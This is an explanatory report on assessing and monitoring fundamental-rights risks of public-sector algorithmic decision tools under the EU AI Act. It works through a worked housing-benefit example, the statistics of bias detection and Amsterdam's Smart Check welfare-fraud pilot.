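*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (Scott, 2025), a report for the Spanish consumer federation CECU, notes that most of the Act's provisions target providers. Article 27 applies to deployers, but one criticism is that it covers few private companies outside public services, credit and insurance. A job applicant rejected by a private employer's software can still rely on equality law, but nobody had to assess beforehand how that employer's use of the software might affect applicants.

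Article 27 also does not require the deployer to consult anyone. Recital 96 only suggests involving stakeholders, which the preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* develops into a participatory procedure. The GDPR is slightly stricter on DPIAs, since it requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, included a public consultation on the template among its ten recommendations, and the Commission is now holding one. The consultation lets outsiders comment on the template, but an applicant for housing benefit still has no say in how the local welfare office fills it in.

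The loss is practical as well as democratic. A tenants' advice centre could probably tell the municipality in an hour that passports, payslips and leases often spell the same foreign name differently, whereas a project team might not discover this until complaints arrive.

Critics also fear that deployers will fill in the form once and file it. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and is meant mainly for public authorities. Timing also matters, because a municipality that starts its FRIA after signing a four-year contract can hardly decide against using the tool.

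The Act makes it too easy to file the form away. Article 27 requires deployers to plan for risks that materialise, but does not expressly require them to look for those risks during use. Article 26 contains the duty to monitor, but ties it to the provider's instructions. If the FRIA lists the spelling problem and the vendor's instructions do not, the municipality could conclude that neither article obliges anyone to count the requests for extra proof. A careful municipality will copy every risk from its FRIA into its monitoring plan, whatever the instructions contain.

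There is still a good case for a short, standard form. A small welfare office has no human rights lawyer, and if the law required a long study, the office would probably pay a consultant to write one and file it without reading it. A regulator that receives 40 assessments of the same tool can compare them only if they answer the same questions. FRA's findings also support some standardisation, because people who do not know where to begin need a list of questions. According to Frassinelli (2025), the agency wants guidance on FRIAs to cover the main rights and give practical examples from each high-risk sector. It also wants independent, well-resourced oversight to back up self-assessment.

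Specificity probably matters more than length in these assessments. "Risk of bias; staff check the results" and "Applicants whose names come from another alphabet may get more requests for proof; we compare waiting times every quarter" each fit on one line of a form. A regulator can do almost nothing with the first entry but can check the second a year later. The final template will be much more useful if it requires deployers to state which group could be harmed, how the harm would happen and what sign would reveal it.

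### Mantelero's method for rating the risks

Article 27 requires the assessment to list specific risks of harm but prescribes no method for judging how serious they are. Mantelero has proposed one. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the origins of the duty to carry out the assessment and sets out the key elements of a model template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) turns the method into guidance for researchers who apply for EU funding.

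1. Plan and scope. Describe the system, its purpose and its setting, identify who may be affected, and list the rights at stake and how the system could harm each.
2. Rate the likelihood of harm to each right. This depends on how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach.
3. Rate the severity for each right. This depends on how bad the harm would be and how hard it would be to repair.
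4. Combine likelihood and severity into one level for that right: low, medium, high or very high.
5. Choose measures that reduce the risk, starting with the rights at the highest level.
6. Rate each right again with the measures in place. What is left is the residual risk, and the deployer decides whether it can justify using the system at that level.

The method uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights. Suppose a municipality rates the risk to non-discrimination as high, the risk to an effective remedy as very high, and the risks to three other rights as low. If it converted the levels to numbers from 1 to 4, the average would be (3 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 2, or medium. Adding five more rights rated low would reduce the average to 1.5, although the risks to applicants would not have changed. Converting the levels to numbers would also treat the step from low to medium as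 equal to the step from high to very high, although nobody has measured the size of these steps.

When harm is rated in words, two honest assessors may disagree about whether a week's delay is a medium or a high harm, and the method gives them no way to resolve this. They can at least write down their reasons so that a third person can see where they differ.

The two versions differ mainly in their audience. The 2024 paper is for deployers under Article 27, while the 2026 guidance is for research projects and combines the FRIA with the EU's existing ethics review. The guidance has one questionnaire for researchers and another for reviewers, who, according to Rijo, should ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one. It also contains a case study and examples of how AI can affect rights under 35 articles of the Charter, which a municipality could use as a checklist.

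The guidance thus applies the FRIA to an area that the Act partly exempts. Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The guidance is explicitly not official EU guidance and creates no new obligations. It is also less recent than its date suggests. Rijo points out that Mantelero consulted the cited websites between January and May 2024 and that the guidance does not mention the Omnibus. A municipality has to consult the regulation itself for the amended rule on DPIAs.

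Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, offers free software based on Mantelero's approach. It runs on Windows, macOS and Linux, and the deployer uses it to rate four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Such a tool can keep the ratings consistent, but the deployer still has to know enough about its applicants to choose the ratings.

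### The method applied to the housing tool

Suppose a municipality assesses two rights before it starts using the tool. It first agrees on a rule for combining levels. Two equal levels give the same level, two neighbouring levels give the higher one, and levels further apart give the level one step below the higher. This rule is invented for the example, and other rules are defensible. The municipality should fix its rule before rating anything, so that nobody can adjust it to get a convenient answer.

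**Non-discrimination.** The municipality suspects that the tool asks for extra proof more often when an applicant's documents spell their name in different ways. To test this, it enters 50 pairs of invented applications into a trial version. The facts in each pair are identical, but one applicant has a name from another alphabet, with the spelling variations that caseworkers know from real documents. The tool asks for extra proof from 15 of the 50 applicants with these names and from 2 of the other 50.

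The municipality rates the probability of harm as high. The number of people affected is harder to rate because it depends on the comparison group. Among applicants with such names, 30% would get a request, which the municipality rates as medium, making the overall risk high. But they make up only 20 of its 200 monthly applicants, so the requests would reach about 6 people in 200, or 3%. That looks low and would make the overall risk medium. The 30% figure is the right one for assessing discrimination, because with the 3% figure a minority's disadvantage would count less the smaller the minority is.

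The municipality rates the harm as medium, since most of those affected would wait a week longer. It also rates the difficulty of repair as medium, because it can pay the money later but someone who has given up must apply again. The advice centre might well rate the harm as high, having seen what a week's delay does to a family already behind on rent.

To reduce the risk, the vendor changes the tool to accept common variants of a name, and the municipality tells caseworkers not to ask for proof because of spelling alone. When the test is repeated, the tool makes requests in 3 of the 50 cases, against 2 in the comparison group. The residual risk is medium. Fifty pairs are too few to show that the difference has disappeared, so the difference stays on the monitoring list.

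**Effective remedy.** Article 47 of the Charter gives people the right to an effective remedy before a court. To use it, an applicant has to know that a decision was made and why. The trial version of the tool displays a recommendation without the facts behind it. Caseworkers who follow it would send a standard letter stating that the applicant does not meet the conditions.

Every refused applicant would get this letter, so the municipality rates the number of people affected as very high and the probability as high. Losing housing benefit wrongly is a serious harm, and it may be almost impossible to repair after the appeal deadline because the refusal becomes final. The overall risk is very high, and the municipality decides not to start until it has dealt with the risk.

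The municipality asks the vendor to show which facts led to each recommendation. Caseworkers must state the reason for a refusal in their own words and name the document it is based on. A colleague who has not seen the recommendation handles any objection, and the municipality commits to reopening wrongful refusals even after the deadline. A legal aid adviser then reads 30 trial letters and finds a clear reason in 28, and the risk falls to medium.

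| | Non-discrimination, before measures | Non-discrimination, after | Effective remedy, before measures | Effective remedy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Number of people affected | Medium | Low | Very high | Low |
| Likelihood | High | Medium | Very high | Low |
| How bad the harm is | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Difficulty of repair | Medium | Medium | Very high | Medium |
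| Severity | Medium | Medium | Very high | High |
| Overall level | High | Medium | Very high | Medium |

The right to a remedy also affects how well the municipality can monitor the other rights. Successful appeals are one of its few signs of wrongful refusals, and people who cannot understand a letter are less likely to appeal. A tool that weakened this right could therefore reduce the number of appeals and appear to perform better as a result.

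### Answers that only the provider can give

The municipality could test the spelling rule because the vendor gave it a trial version. Other questions it cannot answer by itself at all.

| Question for the vendor | What the municipality can do without an answer |
|---|---|
| Which groups were missing or rare in the data used to develop the tool? | Almost nothing; it can only guess from errors later |
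| How accurate is the tool for people with several jobs or hourly contracts? | Test invented applications, or run the tool in the background and compare |
| Which facts trigger a request for extra proof? | Vary one fact at a time in invented applications, which will miss combinations |
| Can the tool show why it recommended a refusal? | Have caseworkers establish the reasons from the file |
| What will the next update change, and who will be told? | Repeat its tests after every update it notices |

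Article 13 requires the provider to include much of this in the instructions, but performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and a vendor may argue that people with several jobs are not such a group. Article 13 is also among the postponed provisions. Until it applies to the tool, the municipality has a right to these answers only if the contract or another law gives it one. The best time to ask is therefore during the tender, when the municipality has more bargaining power.

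Article 27 does not exempt deployers whose provider does not respond. A municipality that gets no answer should ask again in writing, keep the correspondence with the FRIA and ask whether any of the other 39 municipalities has the information. It should record the risk as unknown in the FRIA and treat it as high until it has evidence, because otherwise a provider could lower its customers' risk ratings by telling them less.

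The municipality can also limit what the tool does. For example, the tool could run in the background for two months while caseworkers decide 400 applications without seeing its recommendations. The municipality could then examine the cases where the caseworkers' decisions differed from the recommendations. Limiting the tool to recommending approvals is less safe than it sounds, because caseworkers would soon learn that the tool would have refused any file without a recommendation. The municipality should not use the tool if a missing answer concerns a serious risk that it cannot test. Once Article 13 applies, it can also tell the market surveillance authority if the instructions lack required information.

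### The risks to watch in use

The municipality now takes its monitoring list from the FRIA. Some entries are residual risks from the ratings, and others come from the scoping or from questions the vendor has not answered.

| Risk | Right | People affected | Signs to look for | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra proof because of how a name is spelled | Non-discrimination | Applicants whose names come from another alphabet | More requests, longer waits, abandoned claims | Municipality; vendor for the requests |
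| Extra proof because of frequent moves | Non-discrimination | Refugees who have left reception centres | Claims lost over a missing document | Municipality |
| Overtime counted as regular income | Social and housing assistance | People with several jobs | Successful appeals that rise after an update | Both, by combining their data |
| Poor results for hourly workers (vendor has not answered; treated as high) | Social and housing assistance | Hourly workers, including new arrivals in town | Caseworkers often overturn the recommendation | Both |
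| Letters without an understandable reason | Effective remedy | Everyone refused | Questions about the letter, few or late appeals | Municipality |
| Caseworkers confirm recommendations without reading the file | Effective remedy; social and housing assistance | All applicants | Very short handling times, hardly any departures from the recommendation | Municipality; vendor for clicks and times |
| Scores reused to select people for fraud checks | Privacy and data protection | Existing recipients | Staff open scores when no application is pending | Municipality; vendor if it holds the logs |

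## Choosing what to measure and how many cases it takes

The FRIA gave each municipality a list of risks and of signs that might reveal them. Monitoring a sign requires an indicator, which is a quantity that someone tracks over time because a change in it may signal harm. One example is the share of applicants who have to send extra proof. Choosing indicators is fairly easy, but telling a real change from chance is harder when a welfare office makes only 200 decisions a month.

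### From risks to indicators

For each indicator, the municipality writes down a baseline (the normal value) and a threshold (the value at which somebody has to act). It also names an owner, who checks the indicator, and the first action the owner takes when the indicator crosses the threshold. Otherwise, an office can watch a number get worse for a year and do nothing. The figures in the table are invented.

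| Risk from the FRIA | Indicator | Baseline | Threshold | Owner | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims lost over extra proof | Approval rates by group | 50% in both groups | A gap too large for chance | Vendor, from municipal totals | Compare similar files from both groups |
| Poor results for hourly workers | Error rate: wrong decisions in 100 of their files, which a second caseworker decides afresh | 1 | 4 | Municipality's quality officer | Decide these cases without the tool |
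| Caseworkers stop reading files | Override rate: recommendations that caseworkers change, out of 200 a month | 8 | 3 or fewer | Team leader | Recheck 30 confirmed files |
| Overtime counted as regular income | Complaints upheld: successful appeals by people with several jobs, all municipalities | 10 a month | 18 a month | Vendor | Examine the latest update |
| Refusals that are hard to put right | Time to correction: median days from objection to corrected payment | 30 | 45 | Head of the welfare office | Move staff to objections |

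If caseworkers normally change 8 recommendations a month, a threshold of 3 or fewer changes gives a false alarm in about 4% of months, or once every two years. If they stop reading carefully and change only 2 a month on average, the number of changes meets the threshold in 86% of months, so a single municipality can detect the problem quickly. For successful appeals, which normally average 10 a month, a threshold of 18 or more gives a false alarm about once in six years. If the average doubles to 20, each month has a 70% chance of reaching the threshold.

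Every indicator can also move for a harmless reason. Overrides fall when caseworkers stop checking the tool's output, but also when the vendor improves the tool. The error rate helps to tell these apart, because a second caseworker will find more wrong decisions only if checking has stopped. Upheld complaints may fall because there are fewer mistakes, or because applicants cannot understand the letters they receive.

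Software can do much of the counting. *FairMon* (2026) describes a tool that computes fairness measures on a live stream of decisions and plots them over time. Its developers connected it to the EU's public database of content moderation decisions by online platforms. The municipality would still have to choose the measures and thresholds.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Comparing approval rates takes far more data than counting overrides, because one of the groups is usually small. Suppose 5% of applicants belong to an ethnic minority. Each municipality then sees 10 minority applicants a month and 190 others. Suppose it approves 50% of the majority but only 40% of the minority. The number of minority cases it needs to detect this gap is approximately

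n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)/k] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the minority's approval rate, p₂ is the majority's, and k is the number of majority cases for each minority case, in this example 190 ÷ 10 = 19. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if the true rates were equal, the test would still report a gap 5% of the time. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of finding a gap of this size if it exists. The terms of the form p(1 − p) measure how much yes-or-no decisions vary by chance. With the numbers filled in,

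n ≈ 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25/19) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 200

One municipality needs 20 months to collect 200 minority cases. All 40 together see 400 a month and need about two weeks.

| Minority approval rate (majority 50%) | Minority cases needed | One municipality alone | 40 municipalities together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | about 820 | almost 7 years | 2 months |
| 40% | about 200 | 20 months | 2 weeks |
| 30% | about 44 | 4 to 5 months | 3 to 4 days |
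| 20% | about 15 | 6 to 7 weeks | about a day |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. Adding majority cases hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the minority cases needed from 200 to about 190.

A fixed threshold ignores the number of cases. Under the four-fifths rule of US employment regulators, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is a warning sign. If one group's approval rate is 40% and the most successful group's is 50%, the ratio is exactly 80% and just passes, whether the rates come from 10 applicants or 10,000. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose tests that adjust to the size of the group. They calculate that if half of all applicants are refused, a group of 10 needs at least 9 refusals before the gap is statistically significant. A municipality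 looking at one month of minority cases has a group of about that size.

If either group has fewer than 30 approvals or 30 refusals, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian test, which estimates the range of gaps in approval rates compatible with the data. Suppose a municipality approves 4 of 10 minority applicants in a month and 95 of 190 others. The 95% range for the minority approval rate runs from about 34 percentage points below the majority rate to 20 points above it, so the municipality learns almost nothing. With a month of data from all 40 municipalities and the same approval rates, the range narrows to between 5 and 15 points below the majority rate.

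Measuring error rates takes even more data, because only some cases count. To find out how often the tool fails people who are entitled to the benefit, the municipality can use only the applicants who are entitled, perhaps half of its 10. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on a tool for auditing medical risk models, makes the same point about patients. In its simulations, even 8,000 patients per group gave only a 73% chance of detecting a five-point gap in error rates.

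Setting a minimum group size in advance also helps. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) counted a group's selection rate only if the group had at least 100 records, which would take one municipality 10 months to collect. It also ran identical models under different numerical settings to see whether audit results stayed the same. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose margin of error included the threshold, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. A municipality should therefore record a borderline result as undecided rather than as a pass, and keep collecting records.

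### What pooling can hide

Combining the data works well for detecting a fault in the software that all 40 municipalities share, but it can hide a fault that affects only one. Suppose one municipality has set a document rule wrongly and approves only 2 of its 10 minority applicants a month, while the other 39 approve half of theirs. The combined approval rate for the minority is (195 + 2) ÷ 400 = 49.25%, less than one point below the majority's 50%. Detecting that gap in the combined data would take about 37,000 minority cases by the same formula, or more than seven years. In the municipality's own data, the gap is 30 points, and detecting it takes about 15 cases.

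Pooling can also produce a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any municipality. If minority applicants live mainly in towns with high wages, where fewer people of any origin qualify, their combined approval rate will be lower than that of other applicants even if every town treats both groups alike. The vendor should therefore compare the groups within each municipality first and then combine the 40 differences. It should also keep a separate chart for each municipality.

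### False alarms from repeated testing

The formula assumes that someone collects a set number of cases and tests once, but monitoring means testing again every month. If there is no real gap and a municipality tests each month's new cases at the 5% level, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. With five such indicators, it should expect three false alarms a year, and 40 such municipalities should expect 120 between them. Staff who investigate that many false alarms will soon stop taking alarms seriously. Testing all the accumulated data again each month doesn't solve the problem, because the chance of a false alarm still grows with every test.

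*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) offers a test that allows for any number of checks. An imaginary sceptic bets that the system is unfair. For the housing tool, she could start with 1 euro and look at applicants in pairs, one from each group, staking a fifth of her money each time. If the municipality approves the majority applicant and refuses the other, her money grows by 20%. In the reverse case it shrinks by 20%, and if both get the same decision it stays the same. When the approval rates are equal, she neither gains nor loses on average, and the chance that she ever reaches 20 euros is at most 5%. The municipality can check her balance every day and raise the alarm when it reaches 20 euros.

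The drawback of this freedom is that, with approval rates of 50% and 40%, she would need about 300 pairs on average, even though a fifth is the best stake for that gap. In practice nobody knows the gap beforehand, so Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake as results come in. Collecting 300 pairs takes the pooled municipalities about three weeks, which is a small delay, but would take one municipality alone two and a half years.

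Testing the 40 municipalities separately multiplies the false alarms again. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. In the example of the badly set document rule, this raises the number of minority cases needed from 15 to about 32, so the municipality finds the fault after three months instead of six or seven weeks.

Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare ways to combine evidence from many streams of data. With a bettor in each municipality, the Bonferroni rule raises the alarm when any one bettor's balance reaches 800 euros (40 times 20), without using the evidence from the other 39. Multiplying all the balances together raises the alarm much faster if the fault is everywhere, but if only one municipality has a fault, small losses in the others can cancel the evidence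 from that one. Bharti and colleagues construct a balanced test that detects widespread faults much sooner than Bonferroni and takes about as long to detect isolated ones. It would suit the vendor, which cannot know in advance whether a fault will be widespread or isolated.

### Wrongful refusals that nobody discovers

The municipality can calculate an approval rate from its decisions alone, but for an error rate it also needs to know what the right decision was in each case. For refused applicants, it often never finds out. A later income check may reveal that someone was wrongly approved, but if someone is wrongly refused and doesn't appeal, the file is closed without a further check.

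Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. It is well known in lending, where a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers found that testing credit algorithms only on approved applicants misrepresents both their accuracy and their fairness for all applicants.

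Appeals don't fill the gap, because some groups appeal less. Suppose the municipality wrongly refuses 20 of 100 minority applicants, and 10% of those 20 appeal. It also wrongly refuses 10 of 100 majority applicants, and 40% of those 10 appeal. If every appeal succeeds, it will count 2 successful appeals from the minority and 4 from the majority, even though it wrongly refused twice as many minority applicants.

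*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers using a model to predict the missing outcomes. That would be risky for the housing tool, because the model would learn from the same incomplete files. It would be better for a second caseworker to review a random sample of refusals, ask for any missing documents, and then decide each case again without seeing the tool's recommendation. The sample should include extra minority files, because 200 refusals drawn at random from all the municipalities would contain only about a dozen.

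### Why a gap is a reason to investigate

A gap in approval rates may be large enough to rule out chance and still not be discrimination. Suppose the municipality approves 70% of applicants whose income is far below the limit and 20% of those near it, in both the majority and minority groups. If 60% of majority applicants are far below the limit, their approval rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. If 40% of minority applicants are far below it, their rate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. The difference in incomes accounts for the whole ten-point gap.

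But the recorded incomes may be wrong. If minority applicants work more overtime and the tool counts it as regular income, they appear closer to the limit than they are. Comparing people with the same recorded income would then hide the error. An investigator has to read some payslips before accepting income as the explanation. Even a correct and consistent rule may be indirect discrimination if nobody can justify its effect.

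In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should decide whom to compare before they see the outcomes. Otherwise, they could choose the comparison that gives the verdict they want. The regulator, with experts and affected people, first states which characteristics make two applicants comparable and how much regional variation is legitimate. For example, location may justify a higher flood insurance premium but not a lower credit score.

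They tested their procedure on simulated cities in which they knew whether the system was fair. An audit that ignored legitimate regional differences wrongly flagged 15.9% of fair systems, and one that used a threshold from another population wrongly flagged up to 21%. When they calibrated each audit on the population it examined, it wrongly flagged between 3.4% and 6.2%, close to the intended 5%. But the calibrated audit found only 22.4% of the unfair systems, so passing it is weak evidence that a system is fair.

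Even so, a gap should not be presumed harmless. Under EU equality law, a persistent gap between comparable applicants may be enough to shift the burden of proof to the municipality. A gap that crosses the threshold should trigger an inquiry with a deadline. If the possible harm is serious, caseworkers should decide the affected cases without the tool in the meantime.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

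Nobody can compare approval rates by ethnic origin without knowing the applicants' ethnic origin. Keeping this information out of the tool does not make the tool neutral, because other facts, such as the number of past addresses, can stand in for it. The GDPR treats ethnic origin, health, religion and a few other kinds of data as special categories, which organisations may process only under an exception. Age, sex and nationality are not among them, so a municipality can often compare those groups under the ordinary rules.

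The vendor may rely on the exception in Article 4a to meet its duty under Article 10 to detect and correct bias. A municipality may rely on it only to detect and correct bias that is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Parliament and Council also opened the exception to providers and deployers of AI systems and models that are not high-risk.

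Both parties must first rule out alternatives such as synthetic and anonymised data. The municipality can use the invented pairs of applications from the FRIA to test how the tool reacts to a name, so it needs no sensitive data for that. It has a good argument that it needs real data to compare which applicants give up after a request for extra proof, because the invented pairs cannot show this. It must then replace names with codes, limit reuse, control and document access, and record why no other data would suffice.

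The municipality must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. This makes continuous monitoring harder, because the municipality may want to check a year later that the correction still works. It can keep anonymous totals, which are no longer personal data. It can also share these totals with the vendor without breaching the ban on giving other parties access to the data, and the vendor needs only the number of approvals and refusals in each group to run the pooled test. In a small town, however, a total showing one refused applicant may identify a family, so quarterly totals are safer than monthly ones.

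Civil society groups have objected to the wider exception. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* calls it worrying, while accepting that detecting bias matters, and EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists the processing of special-category data among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakens or complicates. Mondaq reported that the EU's data protection bodies, in their opinion on the proposal, wanted such processing limited to cases where it is strictly necessary and the risk from bias is sufficiently serious. The final text requires strict necessity but sets no explicit minimum for how serious the risk must be.

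The objection has some merit for a welfare office, which might be tempted to use a list of applicants' ethnic origins in its fraud checks. But without the data, nobody could measure the harm to the minority. A separate statistics unit could hold the data and release only totals to the welfare office, which would reduce the danger and still allow the comparison.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

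*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a working public employment system, notes that independent evidence on how public-sector systems behave in real use is scarce. One of the best-documented cases is Smart Check, which Amsterdam developed to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested it for bias, corrected it, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it. Journalists later examined the models and results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes their analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the history.

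Amsterdam began the project in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public. It hoped to investigate fewer applicants and find more of the applications with errors. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each application on 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Developers left out gender, nationality, age and postal codes, and chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

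The city chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Other measures gave different results for the same model.

| Measure for the original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
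| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last one. Lighthouse Reports explains that no correction could have removed all these gaps if the groups really differed in how many applications needed investigating. A municipality that sets an error-rate threshold therefore has to specify which error rate it means.

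The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

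Developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse among the other cases. In tests, most of the gap by nationality disappeared. The gap between parents and people without children grew, but the city had not checked for that.

In the live pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the corrected model, and bias appeared in the other direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. It probably flagged more people partly because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers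 normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold. It is harder to explain why the bias changed direction.

The higher rate for women may be at least partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be about 18%. The margin of error for this gap of about 3 points would be nearly 4 points either way, so there might be no real difference. On these assumptions, the pilot was too small to show whether the model treated women worse.

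Accounts of the pilot also disagree on what the city could compare. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, which left no current baseline. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register mentions an employee who checked the applications the model had flagged. That check would not show whom a caseworker would have selected without the model. As of September 2025, the entry marked the system as out of use but still listed more equal treatment as an advantage, based on the earlier tests.

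Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" state that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. That would probably have provided enough cases to show whether a gap of this size was real, but more people would have faced needless investigations in the meantime. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

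Critics had opposed the project long before these results. The Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to it in March 2022. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought that reweighting could not ensure fairness for people who belong to several groups, such as migrant women. He also asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but do not apply.

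Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping Smart Check meant returning to caseworkers whom the city had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Their argument is a good reason to measure the old process as carefully as the new one, but it does not justify using Smart Check, which was no better than caseworkers at its main task. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

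Amsterdam had built the system itself, so it held both the model and the outcomes. The housing vendor has the model and its 40 customers have the outcomes, so they would have to combine the two first. The journalists had a similar problem because data protection law prevented the city from giving them individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how they sent their tests to the city, whose staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The vendor could likewise send the same test to all 40 municipalities.

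## What the provider monitors

The vendor is the only party that can compare all 40 municipalities, and it knows when the housing tool changes. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout a system's lifetime, so a vendor that only responds to complaints would not comply.

### What Article 72 requires

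The monitoring must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, human oversight and accuracy. Hacker and colleagues describe Article 72 as extending the risk management required by Article 9 over time. Before release, the provider estimates how likely each harm is. After release, it must check these estimates against real use and correct them.

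The vendor must set out how it will do this in a written plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which a regulator can demand. The Act does not require the vendor to show the plan to customers, so a municipality that wants to read it should ask during the tender.

The Omnibus made the official template for the monitoring plan less binding. Originally, the Commission had to specify the plan's required elements in an implementing act, which has legal force. Under the amended text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, it only has to adopt guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. A provider may depart from the guidance if its own plan meets Article 72. This helps providers of unusual systems but makes it harder for a regulator to object that something is missing from a plan.

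Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and the system's risks. It does not mention the provider's size, but Hacker and colleagues want regulators to consider small companies' constraints too. The housing tool's 8,000 monthly applicants depend on it whatever the vendor's size. A small vendor can reasonably track fewer things, but it should choose them by how serious the harm would be.

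Providers of AI in certain regulated products may add these elements to a monitoring plan they already have, if that plan gives equivalent protection. Financial institutions that provide their own systems for purposes such as credit scoring may do the same. The monitoring duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities, so a provider that sells software to the police may know little about uses that can do great harm.

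### A monitoring plan for the housing tool

The vendor's plan might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| What the vendor tracks | Data source | Frequency | Threshold | Responsible | Link to risk management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Fields the tool processes | Monthly | Stability index above 0.1 in any municipality | Data scientist | Check whether earlier tests covered these applicants |
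| Differences between municipalities | Requests for extra proof | Monthly | Rate below 7% or above 23% | Head of customer support | Look for local causes, such as settings |
| New versions | Old and new recommendations on the same files | Before each release and for a month after | In any group, at least 6 more new errors than corrected ones | Head of product safety | Rate the affected risks again |
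| Suppliers' components | 200 invented applications with known answers | Weekly | Any changed answer without a release | Lead developer | Treat the supplier's change as a new version |
| Connected systems | Questions to municipalities | Twice a year | Any new system that feeds the tool or uses its scores | Head of customer support | Look for new ways in which harm could arise |
| Wrongful refusals | Municipal totals of successful appeals | Monthly | 18 by people with several jobs | Head of product safety | Correct the estimated likelihood of harm |

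The head of product safety should have the authority to stop a release and should not report to the sales department.

### Comparing the municipalities

Suppose the tool requests extra proof in 15% of applications on average. With only 200 applications a month in each municipality, chance alone moves a municipality's rate by a few percentage points. If the vendor investigated every municipality below 10% or above 20%, it would have one or two false alarms a month. With limits of 7% and 23%, it would have about one every two years.

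If one municipality reaches 25%, the vendor can first check the settings and equipment, often from its own office. When all the municipalities with a certain document scanner have high rates, the scanner is the likely cause. If neither settings nor equipment explains the rate, the applicants may differ, and the vendor has to ask the municipality about them. Comparing municipalities can't reveal a fault that affects all of them equally, because none of them stands out.

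### Detecting shifts in applications and recommendations

The vendor can also compare this month's applicants with those on whom it tested the tool. Lenders often use the population stability index for this:

index = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ bᵢ)

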